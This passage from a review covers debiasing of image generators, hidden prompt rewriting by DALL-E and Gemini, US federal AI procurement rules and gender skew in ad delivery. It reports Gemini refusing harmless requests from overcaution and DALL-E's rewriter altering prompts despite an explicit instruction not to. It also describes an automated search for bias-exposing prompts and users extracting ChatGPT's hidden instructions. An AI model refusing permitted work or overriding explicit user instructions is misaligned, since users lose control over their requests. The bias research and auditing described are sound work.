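This result came from adding a small set of adjustable numbers to the text encoder. Training just five artificial "words" and placing them before each prompt worked almost as well, with a score of 12. Training the denoising network as well as the text encoder lowered the score to 8.5, but training the denoising network could spoil the skin texture of faces. It also led the model to generate some people whom the classifier counted as one gender although they looked like the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing only the parts that process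 language.

### Moving the job title between "male" and "female"

A text encoder turns a request into numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in space. *LightFair* measures the distance from each job title to the average position of pictures of men in that job, and to the average position of pictures of women in it. "CEO" is closer to the average for men, and "nurse" to the average for women. Across 80 occupations, the larger the difference between the two distances, the greater the gender skew in the generated pictures tended to be.

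DebiasVL, a method from 2023, tries to remove the gender part of these numbers completely, with erratic results. Shen and colleagues found that it raised the skew score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 33.5 to 49, almost the maximum, while *LightFair* reports that it cut the score on version 2.1 from 42.5 to 21.5. After gender is erased from the request, the network still has to draw someone, and the erasure does not require it to draw women and men equally often.

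*LightFair* instead fine-tunes the text encoder so that a job title is equally far from both genders. For "doctor", it generates pictures of male and female doctors, gives their backgrounds less weight and calculates an average position for each gender. Training then makes the distances from "doctor" to these two positions equal. It also keeps "doctor" close to the pictures of doctors and encourages equal picture quality for women and men.

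The average skew score fell from 36.5 to 15 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 42.5 to 16.5 on version 2.1. Measures of picture quality stayed the same or improved, as did a score for how well the pictures matched the prompt. However, that score is calculated with CLIP, and the method trains the encoder using distances in CLIP's space, so the score may favour the method.

#### The same idea in video

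Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, adapted this approach to Open-Sora, a video generator, without training anything. For a request about a doctor, the software also encodes "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" and draws an arc between the two positions. It then measures how far the original request is from each end, as an angle, and picks a new point on the arc:

distance from the female end, as a share of the arc = angle to the male end / (angle to the male end + angle to the female end)

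If "a doctor" is 20 degrees from the male end and 30 from the female end, the new point is 20 / 50 = 40 percent of the way from female to male. The request had leaned towards men and now leans slightly towards women. The full method can also go beyond the ends of the arc.

Zhong and colleagues made 60 videos for each of four jobs and reported a score for how far the gender mix was from even. Converted back into shares, the scores based on human labels imply that the majority gender's share fell from 100 to about 78 percent for CEOs, from 96 to 68 percent for doctors and from 99 to 71 percent for nurses. Teachers were already fairly balanced, at 63 percent, and hardly changed. An AI model's labels suggested that the teachers had become slightly less balanced, but with 60 videos that could be chance.

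A video version of the coin flip, which added "female person" or "male person" to the request, came closer to an even split for CEOs, doctors and nurses. But its videos were less realistic and moved less smoothly, and most viewers ranked those from Zhong and colleagues higher.

The two methods apply their corrections at different times. *LightFair* uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps, because the outline of a doctor appears before details such as hair and facial features. Correcting from the start left stray objects in some pictures. Zhong and colleagues correct from the start and return to the original numbers after at least half the steps, because later changes can make a video flicker. The two schedules partly overlap, since both corrections are active between a quarter and half of the way through.

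Both methods rely on CLIP-type encoders, while many newer generators use other language models. Open-Sora uses T5 as well as CLIP. When Zhong and colleagues corrected T5, alone or together with CLIP, the gender balance for CEOs and doctors was about as poor as with no correction. They blame over-correction and describe reliable correction of T5 as an unsolved problem.

### Finding the features that carry gender

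Individual numbers inside a neural network rarely have a clear meaning, because each one helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites them as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The few nonzero entries are easier to interpret, and one might respond mainly to gender. The autoencoder can turn the list back into the original numbers, so researchers can change an entry and see how the picture changes.

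Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder's output for about 257,000 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the autoencoder's average feature values for women from those for men. When a user names one of these occupations, the software removes a small amount of this difference from the text encoder's output. For any other occupation, it uses a mixture of the stored differences, giving more weight to closer matches.

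The paper describes the reduction in skew as substantial, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4 the average share of the majority gender only fell from 85.2 to 83.5 percent. With ten pictures for each of 83 jobs, a change that small could be chance. On Stable Diffusion XL the reduction was larger, a little over 6 percent, but a standard score for picture quality and variety dropped by a quarter.

The method subtracts "men minus women" for every occupation, which pushes images of surgeons towards women but would push images of nurses the same way. Unless the researchers reversed the sign for jobs that the model already draws as women, the correction would skew those jobs further towards women.

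*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to the denoising network instead. Its method, DiffLens, calculates how strongly each entry affects the gender in the picture and selects the most influential ones to adjust. Developers need to run this search only once per model.

### When the user names a gender

A user who asks for a female surgeon should get one, whatever the target gender ratio for surgeons. If the software chose a gender at random, with equal odds, whenever a prompt included a job title, it would push half of these pictures towards men. It must therefore first check whether the prompt states a gender.

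A model corrected internally to draw more female doctors often struggles to draw a male doctor on request, according to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026). The paper therefore tests each of 34 occupations with a neutral prompt and with one that names the gender the original model favoured.

DebiasVL failed worst. When Wu and colleagues used it with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked for women in various jobs, 99.6 percent of the pictures showed men. Their own method reduced the share of pictures with the wrong gender on the same model from 0.84 to 0.06 percent, but it introduced a few such errors on Stable Diffusion XL, which had made none.

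Developers can also require that a corrected model still follow the prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues did this in *Strike a POSE* (2026) when they tried to correct differences in how models portray women and men at work. Their method switches over at an adjustable denoising step. They chose the highest setting that kept the model's accuracy on stated gender, as measured by CLIP, within 2 percentage points of the original. Only one combination of job and model, firefighters in Stable Diffusion 2.0, needed a separate setting, because its accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points.

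### Several people, race and age

Shen and colleagues trained their model on single portraits, but the correction also worked for pictures of two or three people in the same job. When every face was counted, the skew score fell from 21.5 to 9 for two people and from 21 to 8 for three. The method in *LightFair* did less well with groups. For three people, it lowered the score from 23 to 15 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only from 35 to 31 on version 2.1.

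Neither test covers the problem Wan and Chang found with DALL-E 3, which gives the man the senior job when it depicts one man and one woman in the same picture.

Correcting bias in one characteristic can worsen it in another. When Shen and colleagues corrected only race, the skew score for gender rose from 33.5 to 37. When they aimed for equal shares of the eight combinations of two genders and four racial groups, the gender score fell to 8 and the shares of the racial groups also became much more even, but the share of people whom software judged to be about 39 or older fell from 20 to 15 percent.

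They then added an age target of 25 percent older people, and the model reached 24.8 percent on average with almost no effect on the other results. They applied the target within each gender and racial group so that the model couldn't meet it by generating, for example, young white women and old Black men. This kind of control requires the developer to name every characteristic in advance, and any left out could drift unnoticed, as age did before they added it.

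### Unfamiliar jobs and detailed prompts

Corrections have carried over to new occupations fairly easily. The main result from Shen and colleagues comes from jobs they kept out of training. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports more varied pictures of extra occupations, such as carpenters and judges, from the newer FLUX model. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) shows more balanced pictures of lawyers, pilots and librarians, and of its main occupations when the prompt was reworded. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found its groups without gender labels, in pictures for a single prompt, "a photo of a person", and its correction still reduced the skew for doctors and other jobs.

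The corrections work less well when a prompt contains more than a job title, as ordinary users' prompts often do. Shen and colleagues tested 40 prompts taken from web captions, such as one for an oil painting of a philosopher reading. Their model corrected for both gender and race had a skew score of 16 on these prompts, twice its score on the short prompt used in training. *LightFair* reports a similar test with 30 such prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which correction lowered the score only from 30.5 to 24.

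#### An automatic search for prompts that bring the skew back

Researchers who write their own test prompts may miss the ones that cause trouble. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a language model look for them. It wrote prompts one piece at a time, with instructions not to mention gender. At each stage, small classifiers read the image generator's internal activity and estimated how often the unfinished prompt would produce a man. The software kept the versions that scored best on:

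score = log(probability of the text) + λ × log(average probability of a man)

The first part favours natural language, and a larger λ puts more weight on finding skewed prompts. The researchers collected 100 prompts for each test, removed any that revealed a gender and generated ten pictures from each remaining prompt. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two corrected versions of it, one fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' method and one using DiffLens. The table gives the share of men.

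| Prompts | Uncorrected | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts with only a job title | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Prompts from a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Prompts from a language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Prompts from the guided search | 91% | 76% | 67% |

Neither corrected model passed. The fine-tuned model looked balanced on short prompts like those it was trained on, but the search raised its share of men to 76 percent. DiffLens over-corrected on short prompts, producing mostly women, and the search changed that to mostly men. Both models still resisted the search better than the uncorrected one.

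The fine-tuned model's bias could be exposed without the search. A language model used simply to favour men reached 73 percent, within the margin of error of the guided result. Many of the words that increased the share of men related to thought or technology, such as "focusing" and "computer". In the uncorrected model, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent.

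The fine-tuned model was much harder to steer towards generating women. With prompts searched for specifically to produce women, only 42 percent of the pictures showed women, compared with 51 percent for short prompts. The model's correction for race also weakened outside the training template. Black people made up 23 percent of the pictures for short prompts, close to the 25 percent that an equal split between four groups would give, but 13 percent for the language model's prompts.

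These results come from prompts designed to cause failures, so they do not show how often a typical user would see one. The ordinary prompts from the language model are a fairer guide. With those prompts, 59 percent of the people in the fine-tuned model's images were men, plus or minus about 6 points.

Prompts that expose a failure can also help repair it. Plitsis and colleagues trained one copy of the fine-tuned model for another 2,000 rounds on prompts from their search, and a second copy for just as long on standard job prompts. A new search produced 47 percent men from the copy trained on search prompts and 71 percent from the other. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covered only prompts that favour men.

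### Who sets the target

Most of these methods can aim for something other than an even split. With the coin flip, the operator only has to change the odds, for example to 70/30 or to match a country's labour statistics. *Fair Diffusion* presents this as giving users control, and acknowledges that someone could use it to make a skew worse. Fine-tuning fixes the target during training, so whoever trains the model chooses for everyone who uses it later. Papers often call the person who sets the target a "user", but in a commercial service that person would normally work for the company.

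*FairGen* (2025) steers pictures towards any chosen mix during generation, but explicitly leaves the definition of a fair mix outside its scope. Smith and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose their target and what they gave up for it. They also note that the field has no standard test for comparing corrections and that some researchers have not released their code. They want a shared test that measures remaining skew, picture quality, how closely pictures follow the prompt, performance on new subjects and side effects together, because a method can do well on one by doing badly on another.

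It is unclear whether any company uses these methods in a product. Researchers developed and tested them mainly on open models, and outsiders cannot inspect the inner workings of most commercial generators. Shen and colleagues have published add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so anyone who runs that model can apply their correction, but using it on a newer generator would require further training.

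## Rewriting the user's request to diversify pictures

Correcting a generator itself requires access to the model and often more training. A company can get a similar effect by changing the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. If a user types "a surgeon" and the software changes this to "a surgeon, female", the generator will usually draw a woman, even if it draws only men when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

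Prompt rewriting of this kind has four steps:

1. Software checks whether the request includes a person whose gender or ethnicity the user hasn't specified.
2. If so, it picks a gender, an ethnicity or both, either at random with fixed odds or by leaving the choice to a language model.
3. It adds words for these traits to the request.
4. The generator draws a picture from the new text.

If the generator always follows the added words, the result is easy to calculate:

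share of women shown = d × t + (1 − d) × m

Here d is the share of requests that the software rewrites, t is the share of those in which it asks for a woman, and m is the share of women the generator draws on its own. If a generator draws 3 percent of surgeons as women, rewriting 80 percent of requests and asking for a woman in half of those raises the share to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 3 ≈ 41 percent. Rewriting requests doesn't change the generator, so anyone who uses it without the software still gets 3 percent.

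Users can add such words themselves by asking for "a female surgeon" or for diversity in general. They then know what they asked for, and only their own pictures change. When a product adds the words, it affects everyone who types a neutral prompt, including people who would never have thought about gender and people who never learn that their prompt was changed.

### The words on the signs

OpenAI introduced such a method for DALL-E 2 on 18 July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique "applied at the system level" to requests for a person that don't specify race or gender, such as "firefighter", but does not explain how it works. In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Without the underlying percentages, readers can't tell whether this was a rise from 1 to 12 percent or from 8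 to 96. The figure also measures users' impressions of diversity, not the share of women pictured in any job.

Users began to work out the method the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished request "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports a similar test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, whose unfinished request for pixel art of a person with a sign produced a woman and the word "FEMALE". If software adds "female" to the end of an unfinished request, the generator treats it as the text of the sign. Readable words rarely appeared in such pictures unless the request contained them, so the signs were good evidence that software had added these words.

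OpenAI then told New Scientist that it added a race and gender to underspecified requests, "with weights based on the world's population". About half the world's people are women, so this means aiming for an even gender split in every job, including nursing and surgery. The signs could not show how often the software changed a request. According to Offert and Phan, it changed only some, and images from the rest would have kept the generator's own skew.

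### ChatGPT writes the prompt

For DALL-E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT turn each short request into a detailed description. *Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023) quotes parts of ChatGPT's hidden instructions for this task, which users had extracted. ChatGPT had to state each person's descent and gender, and avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. Unless the user asked for a particular number of pictures, it had to write four descriptions, as diverse as possible. The quoted passages don't specify how often to choose each gender, so the share of women depended on which gender ChatGPT tended to pick.

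OpenAI scored the system on how closely it followed the company's guidelines. Better instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a second model revise ChatGPT's text raised it to as high as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, partly because the extra revision took time. In one error OpenAI published, ChatGPT put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman into a scene about tiny potato kings. In another, the word "Japanese" in a description of an elderly man in a park also changed the scenery behind him.

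### Mostly women in 28 of 30 jobs

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated 50 pictures for each of 30 occupations and activities. DALL-E 3 produced more women than men for 28 of them, and women made up 82 percent of its surgeons, 78 percent of its CEOs and 73 percent of its pilots. If each picture were equally likely to show a man or a woman, a set of 50 would include at least 41 women, as the surgeon set did, only about three times in a million, so something was favouring women. The share of women among the pictured surgeons was 60 percentage points higher than among surgeons in the US workforce.

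The paper's averages imply that about 84 percent of the nurses in DALL-E 3's pictures were women, almost the same share as among the surgeons. If that is right, the choice between these two jobs barely affected the gender shown, and a general tendency to show women had replaced the stereotype.

Hammad and Sowah think the rewriting caused this skew. OpenAI's API returned the rewritten prompt with each picture, so they could see that "A Doctor" had become a long description of a South Asian woman in a white coat. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the software still rewrote it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his 40s.

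Another possible cause is DALL-E 3 itself, which tended to draw women even before OpenAI tuned the rewriting. If ChatGPT named a gender every time, as it did in both examples, DALL-E 3's tendency would hardly matter, and ChatGPT must have picked women for about four in five surgeons. If ChatGPT sometimes left gender out, DALL-E 3 could have supplied many of the women. Counting the gender words in the rewritten prompts would settle the question, but Hammad and Sowah give only examples.

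The result may also depend on when the pictures were generated. Hammad and Sowah cite an earlier Charles Sturt University study in which women made up only 29.7 percent of DALL-E 3's pictures of people in medical fields. They suspect that OpenAI changed the system between the two studies.

### When the user asks for diversity

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested wording that any user could add to a prompt. It compared neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with longer versions that asked for a single person, no stereotypes, and diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch". The researchers planned ten pictures for each combination of model, job and wording. The table shows the percentage of women with the neutral prompt, then with the longer one.

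| Model | CEO | Software engineer | Athlete | Teacher | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 90 → 71 | 70 → 60 | 30 → 29 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 40 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 40 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 40 → 22 | 90 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

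Across all 25 combinations, asking for diversity raised the average share of women from 52 to 75 percent but left the average skew score at 37, so the pictures were no more balanced overall. Grok-2 went from ten male CEOs to ten female ones, and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo did the same with athletes. Three models still drew only female nurses. Only Imagen replaced many of its female nurses with men.

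The example code that Raza and colleagues published asks for one picture at a time. If they generated all the pictures this way, no model could vary the people across a batch. A model told to be diverse when drawing a single CEO might draw a woman, and if it did this ten times, all ten CEOs would be women. That would explain the results for CEOs but not for nurses, since a man would be the unusual choice for a nurse. Perhaps captions that mention diversity often accompany pictures of women, so the word in a prompt makes a model more likely to draw a woman.

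The smaller changes mean little with so few pictures. Grok-2's rise among athletes amounts to one picture, and figures such as 29 and 43 percent suggest that some combinations have only about seven pictures, because the researchers excluded people with rarer ethnic labels. OpenAI probably also rewrote the neutral prompts for DALL-E 3. But a swing from no women to all women in ten pictures is too large to be chance. A user who wants five female and five male engineers would do better to request each group separately.

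### What went wrong with Gemini

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people in early February 2024 and withdrew it about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which ran on the Imagen 2 image model, to avoid violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, because Gemini has users all over the world. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced exactly what the user asked for.

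Raghavan apologised for inaccurate and offensive pictures but did not describe any. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Raghavan said the errors happened because the tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and because the model had gradually become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

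Google stopped generating pictures of people on Thursday 22 February, a day before Raghavan's post, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable", and promised better testing and launch procedures. Six months later, Google's *New in Gemini* announced a new model, Imagen 3. According to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*, pictures of people returned first for paying users who wrote in English, and the new version would not generate children or photorealistic, identifiable individuals.

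Raghavan does not say whether Gemini added words to requests, as DALL-E did, or whether Google had trained the variety into the model. Either way, the mistake was to vary a trait whenever the user hadn't named it, without checking whether different people would all fit the request. Neither "a football player" nor "a German soldier in 1943" contains a word for ethnicity, but the army and the date already establish the soldier's.

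Either a woman or a man fits the request "a surgeon", but only a man fits "a pope". A woman is possible but unlikely for "a surgeon in the 1880s", so a good rule would have to add women less often rather than never. The request for a white veterinarian differs because the user has named the trait, and the software only has to follow the request.

### The argument for rewriting silently

A company could defend unannounced rewriting like this:

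1. A request for "a surgeon" leaves gender open, and a picture of a face has to fill it in.
2. Without correction, most generators fill it in with the stereotype nearly every time.
3. Such uniform pictures can do harm, by strengthening stereotypes or by leaving people out.
4. Adding a word or two makes the pictures more varied at little cost, and takes away nothing the user asked for.
5. Telling users about the change, or asking them first, would interrupt them for little benefit.

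Audits provide good evidence for the claims about open requests and stereotyped results, at least for jobs such as nurse and mechanic. The claim about harm is less certain because experiments have found only small effects on beliefs about familiar jobs. Leaving people out may still be wrong, even if it changes nobody's beliefs. The claim that added words bring variety needs qualifying, because in DALL-E 3 and Grok-2 the added words may just have replaced men with women.

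Only the last premise supports rewriting prompts without telling users. The others would equally justify rewriting them openly. In 2023, according to Willison, ChatGPT users could see the rewritten prompt by clicking on a picture. This didn't inconvenience users who didn't click.

### Accuracy, control, openness and neutrality

Critics who care about accuracy can point to Gemini. Defenders can reply that a better rule would leave popes and Vikings alone, and that a generator which draws only male surgeons is also inaccurate. This supports careful rewriting, but the software has to judge a huge variety of requests. If it rewrites only in clear cases, it will miss many requests for ordinary surgeons, but rewriting more freely will alter some requests where the historical record determines who should appear. Outsiders could tell whether a company had struck a good balance only if it published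 both error rates.

Rewriting can also take a decision away from the user. OpenAI acknowledges that automatic changes may alter a prompt's meaning, carry biases of their own and go against individual preferences. Users who care about gender can name one, but only if they realise that the product is otherwise choosing for them. Even an explicit request may not be enough, as the doctor changed despite an instruction to leave the prompt alone. Without rewriting, however, the training data determine the gender and users have no more say. Concern for control is therefore a reason to offer users a choice, not to leave the original skew in place.

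Offert and Phan, whose main concern is race, write that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". They think it conceals racial injustice while allowing business to continue as usual. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that it was a "sticking plaster". But someone who needs pictures of surgeons benefits from variety whether it comes from changing the request or the model, and corrections inside the model have also left large skews. The objection is more convincing when it concerns secrecy, because hidden rewriting makes a model's bias harder for the public to judge. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that without transparency the public cannot judge how much bias a model has inherited.

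Critics who value political neutrality object that a company with millions of users is imposing its own view of how society should look. Defenders can answer that no setting is neutral, since developers also choose the training data, and leaving requests unchanged favours whatever the web contains. That is true, but it doesn't make every target equally acceptable. An even split between men and women, a split that matches the workforce, and a lean towards women need different justifications, and users can't ask for one if they don't know that the developer has set a target.

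### Showing, asking or offering several

Disclosure is the easiest alternative to silent rewriting. A product can display the text it sent to the generator, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and let the user edit it. But a user who sees that "a doctor" became "a South Asian woman" still doesn't know how likely that change was. The company would also need to publish its rewriting rule, including when it applies and what share of women it aims for. The evidence about what DALL-E 3 disclosed dates from 2023 to 2025, and newer products may reveal more or less.

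A clarifying question gives users the most control, because they answer it before the picture is made. Asking about ethnicity every time someone requests a man or woman walking a dog would be tiresome, however. A question makes more sense when a wrong guess would ruin the picture, for example if the user wants a scene from a royal court but hasn't said whether it is history or fantasy. Users may also answer with the stereotype, so the pictures would still be skewed, but at least the users would have chosen that.

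One picture can show only one gender, but a set can show more than one if the software plans it as a whole. If the software tosses a coin separately for each of four surgeons, one set in eight will show only women or only men. ChatGPT could avoid this by describing two women and two men. Generating four pictures costs about four times as much as generating one. The final audience may also not see the variety, since the people Kay and colleagues asked to choose a picture tended to pick the job's majority gender.

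These options can work together. When a user asks for a picture of an ordinary surgeon, showing two women and two men, along with the prompts, lets the user choose without extra typing. The same mix would be wrong for a portrait of a pope, so the product would still need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of request apart.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on the AI that federal agencies buy. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the faults of diversity, equity and inclusion. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. The order names no products, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links it to 2024 cases involving Google's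 Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful when users seek factual information and that are politically neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to its model, like ChatGPT's instructions for DALL-E 3. Read literally, the order could therefore allow a vendor to aim for equal numbers of female and male surgeons only if the vendor discloses the practice.

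The two principles can also conflict. A rule that raised women's share of generated surgeons from 3 to 22 percent, their share of surgeons in the US workforce, would make the pictures more accurate but would also manipulate representation.

It is also unclear how far the order applies to image generators, because it defines a language model as one that produces text. The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires contracts for language models to include terms on the principles. For image tools, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. A chatbot that rewrites prompts for an image generator is a language model, so it would fall under the stricter rules. The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and will expire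 in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The order was still in force in late 2026, though agencies applied it differently. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October describes compliance as mandatory and supplies template contract language. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, set looser requirements in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the clause had dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language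 of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the changes as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the new wording reduces the room for political pressure on vendors but doesn't eliminate it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. A vendor whose chatbot adds "female" to half of all requests for a surgeon cannot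 tell from that phrase whether the chatbot would pass the government's test.

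## How recommenders and job advertising sort people by gender

Rewriting a prompt can't help with a recommender, which has no prompt and works from predictions about how each user will respond. For a job advertisement, the skew is the difference between women's share of the people who saw the ad and their share of the people who could have seen it.

### Sorting by gender without being told it

A recommender can sort people by gender without data on anyone's gender. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of men and women, and 30 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women follow pages about car repair. These followers have often clicked on ads for garage jobs, so the software predicts that they will click on the next one and shows it to them. Men then make up 83 percent of the people who see the ad. A woman who has fixed her own car for years but follows no such page won't see the ad.

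Platforms hold many such traits, and together they can reveal gender fairly well. Weinsberg and colleagues inferred people's gender from their film ratings with 80 percent accuracy, according to *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Deleting the gender field therefore does not guarantee a balanced audience. After a legal settlement in March 2019, Facebook stopped its software from considering gender when finding audiences for job ads. ProPublica's *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers* describes an ad for drivers that Dolese Bros. placed under the new rules. The company had no gender preference, but 87 percent of the more than 20,000 people who saw the ad were men. Without a second ad for comparison, it is unclear how much of the imbalance came from traits correlated with gender.

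The system then learns from clicks, which come only from people who saw the ad. Suppose each person who sees it, woman or man, has a 1 percent chance of clicking, and the ad reaches 250 women and 750 men. There is about an 8 percent chance that none of the women click, but only a 0.05 percent chance that none of the men do. Software that treated zero clicks from women as proof that they weren't interested would stop showing them the ad and would never collect the clicks that could correct the mistake.

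Developers can guard against this by showing some ads at random or by pooling results from many similar ads. But with pooling, clicks on earlier ads shape the predictions for a new one, so an ad for a mechanic's job can have a skewed audience before anyone has responded to it.

### An auction for a mechanic's job

Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes the company's explanation that the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Total value combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated response rate, and the ad's quality and relevance.

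In an example with invented numbers, a garage bids $1 per click for an ad seeking a mechanic. The platform predicts that 1.1 percent of men and 0.9 percent of women will click, so showing the ad is worth 1.1 cents for a man and 0.9 cents for a woman. The value of the best rival ad is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 cents. The garage therefore wins (1.1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 75 percent of the auctions for men and (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 25 percent of those for women.

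If 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, 750 men and 250 women see the ad. The predictions suggest that men would be 55 percent of the people who click if everyone saw it, but they are 75 percent of the audience. Even if the predictions are exactly right, only about two of the nine women who would have clicked on the ad see it.

Price can add to the skew. Suppose shops also want to reach women, and this raises the value of the best rival ad by 0.05 cents in every auction for a woman. The table shows the effects of price and predictions, separately and together.

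| Invented case | Predicted clicks, men / women | Auctions won, men / women | Men in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differences | 1.0% / 1.0% | 50% / 50% | 50% |
| Only predictions differ | 1.1% / 0.9% | 75% / 25% | 75% |
| Only price differs | 1.0% / 1.0% | 50% / 37.5% | 57% |
| Both differ | 1.1% / 0.9% | 75% / 12.5% | 86% |
| Both differ, and the garage bids $1.30 | 1.1% / 0.9% | 100% / 80% | 56% |

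A higher bid reduces the skew because the garage wins nearly every auction, including most auctions to show ads to women. The skew is worst when an advertiser can barely compete, because a small difference in value then decides many auctions.

### Stereotype, interest or price

An ad for a mechanic's job could reach a mostly male audience for three reasons. The software may have learned a stereotype and so underestimate how many women would click. Women may be less interested on average, so the prediction is accurate, but the auction exaggerates the difference. Or women may be as interested as men but cost more to reach.

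The causes need different remedies, but the advertiser sees the same audience figures in each case. Researchers can partly separate them by changing one thing at a time. If price is the cause, a larger budget should bring in more women, and ads for all kinds of jobs should lean towards men. If the cause is a prediction based on the ad's content, changing the job or the picture should change the skew even when the budget stays the same. Telling a learned stereotype from real interest is hardest, because researchers would need to know how people would have responded to ads they never saw.

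### Science careers and the price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, made the best-known case that ad prices help explain why men see more job advertising than women. They ran a Facebook ad about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries, aimed at all adults. Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, so men received 56 percent of the showings. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45 percent more showings than women.

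Lambrecht and Tucker first checked whether women were less interested in the ad than men. Women who saw it clicked more often than men did, at an average rate of 0.167 percent compared with 0.131 percent. The website therefore received nearly as many clicks from women (3,507) as from men (3,570), even though more men saw the ad.

Women's higher click rate is weaker evidence of equal interest than it seems. If women cost more to reach, a system that weighs price against predicted clicks will show the ad only to the women most likely to click. Those women could click more often than the men even if women in general were less interested. A separate survey avoids this problem. Lambrecht and Tucker showed the ad to 152 Americans and asked them to rate how likely they would be to click, from 1 to 5. Women and men both averaged 2.1.

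Women were 54 percent of Facebook's American users and were more active than men, so a shortage of women on the site does not explain the gap either. The gap also was not clearly related to women's education, employment or legal equality in each country. The equality comparison is rough because the World Bank's index covered only 42 of the countries, and the researchers grouped countries without data with those that scored below the median.

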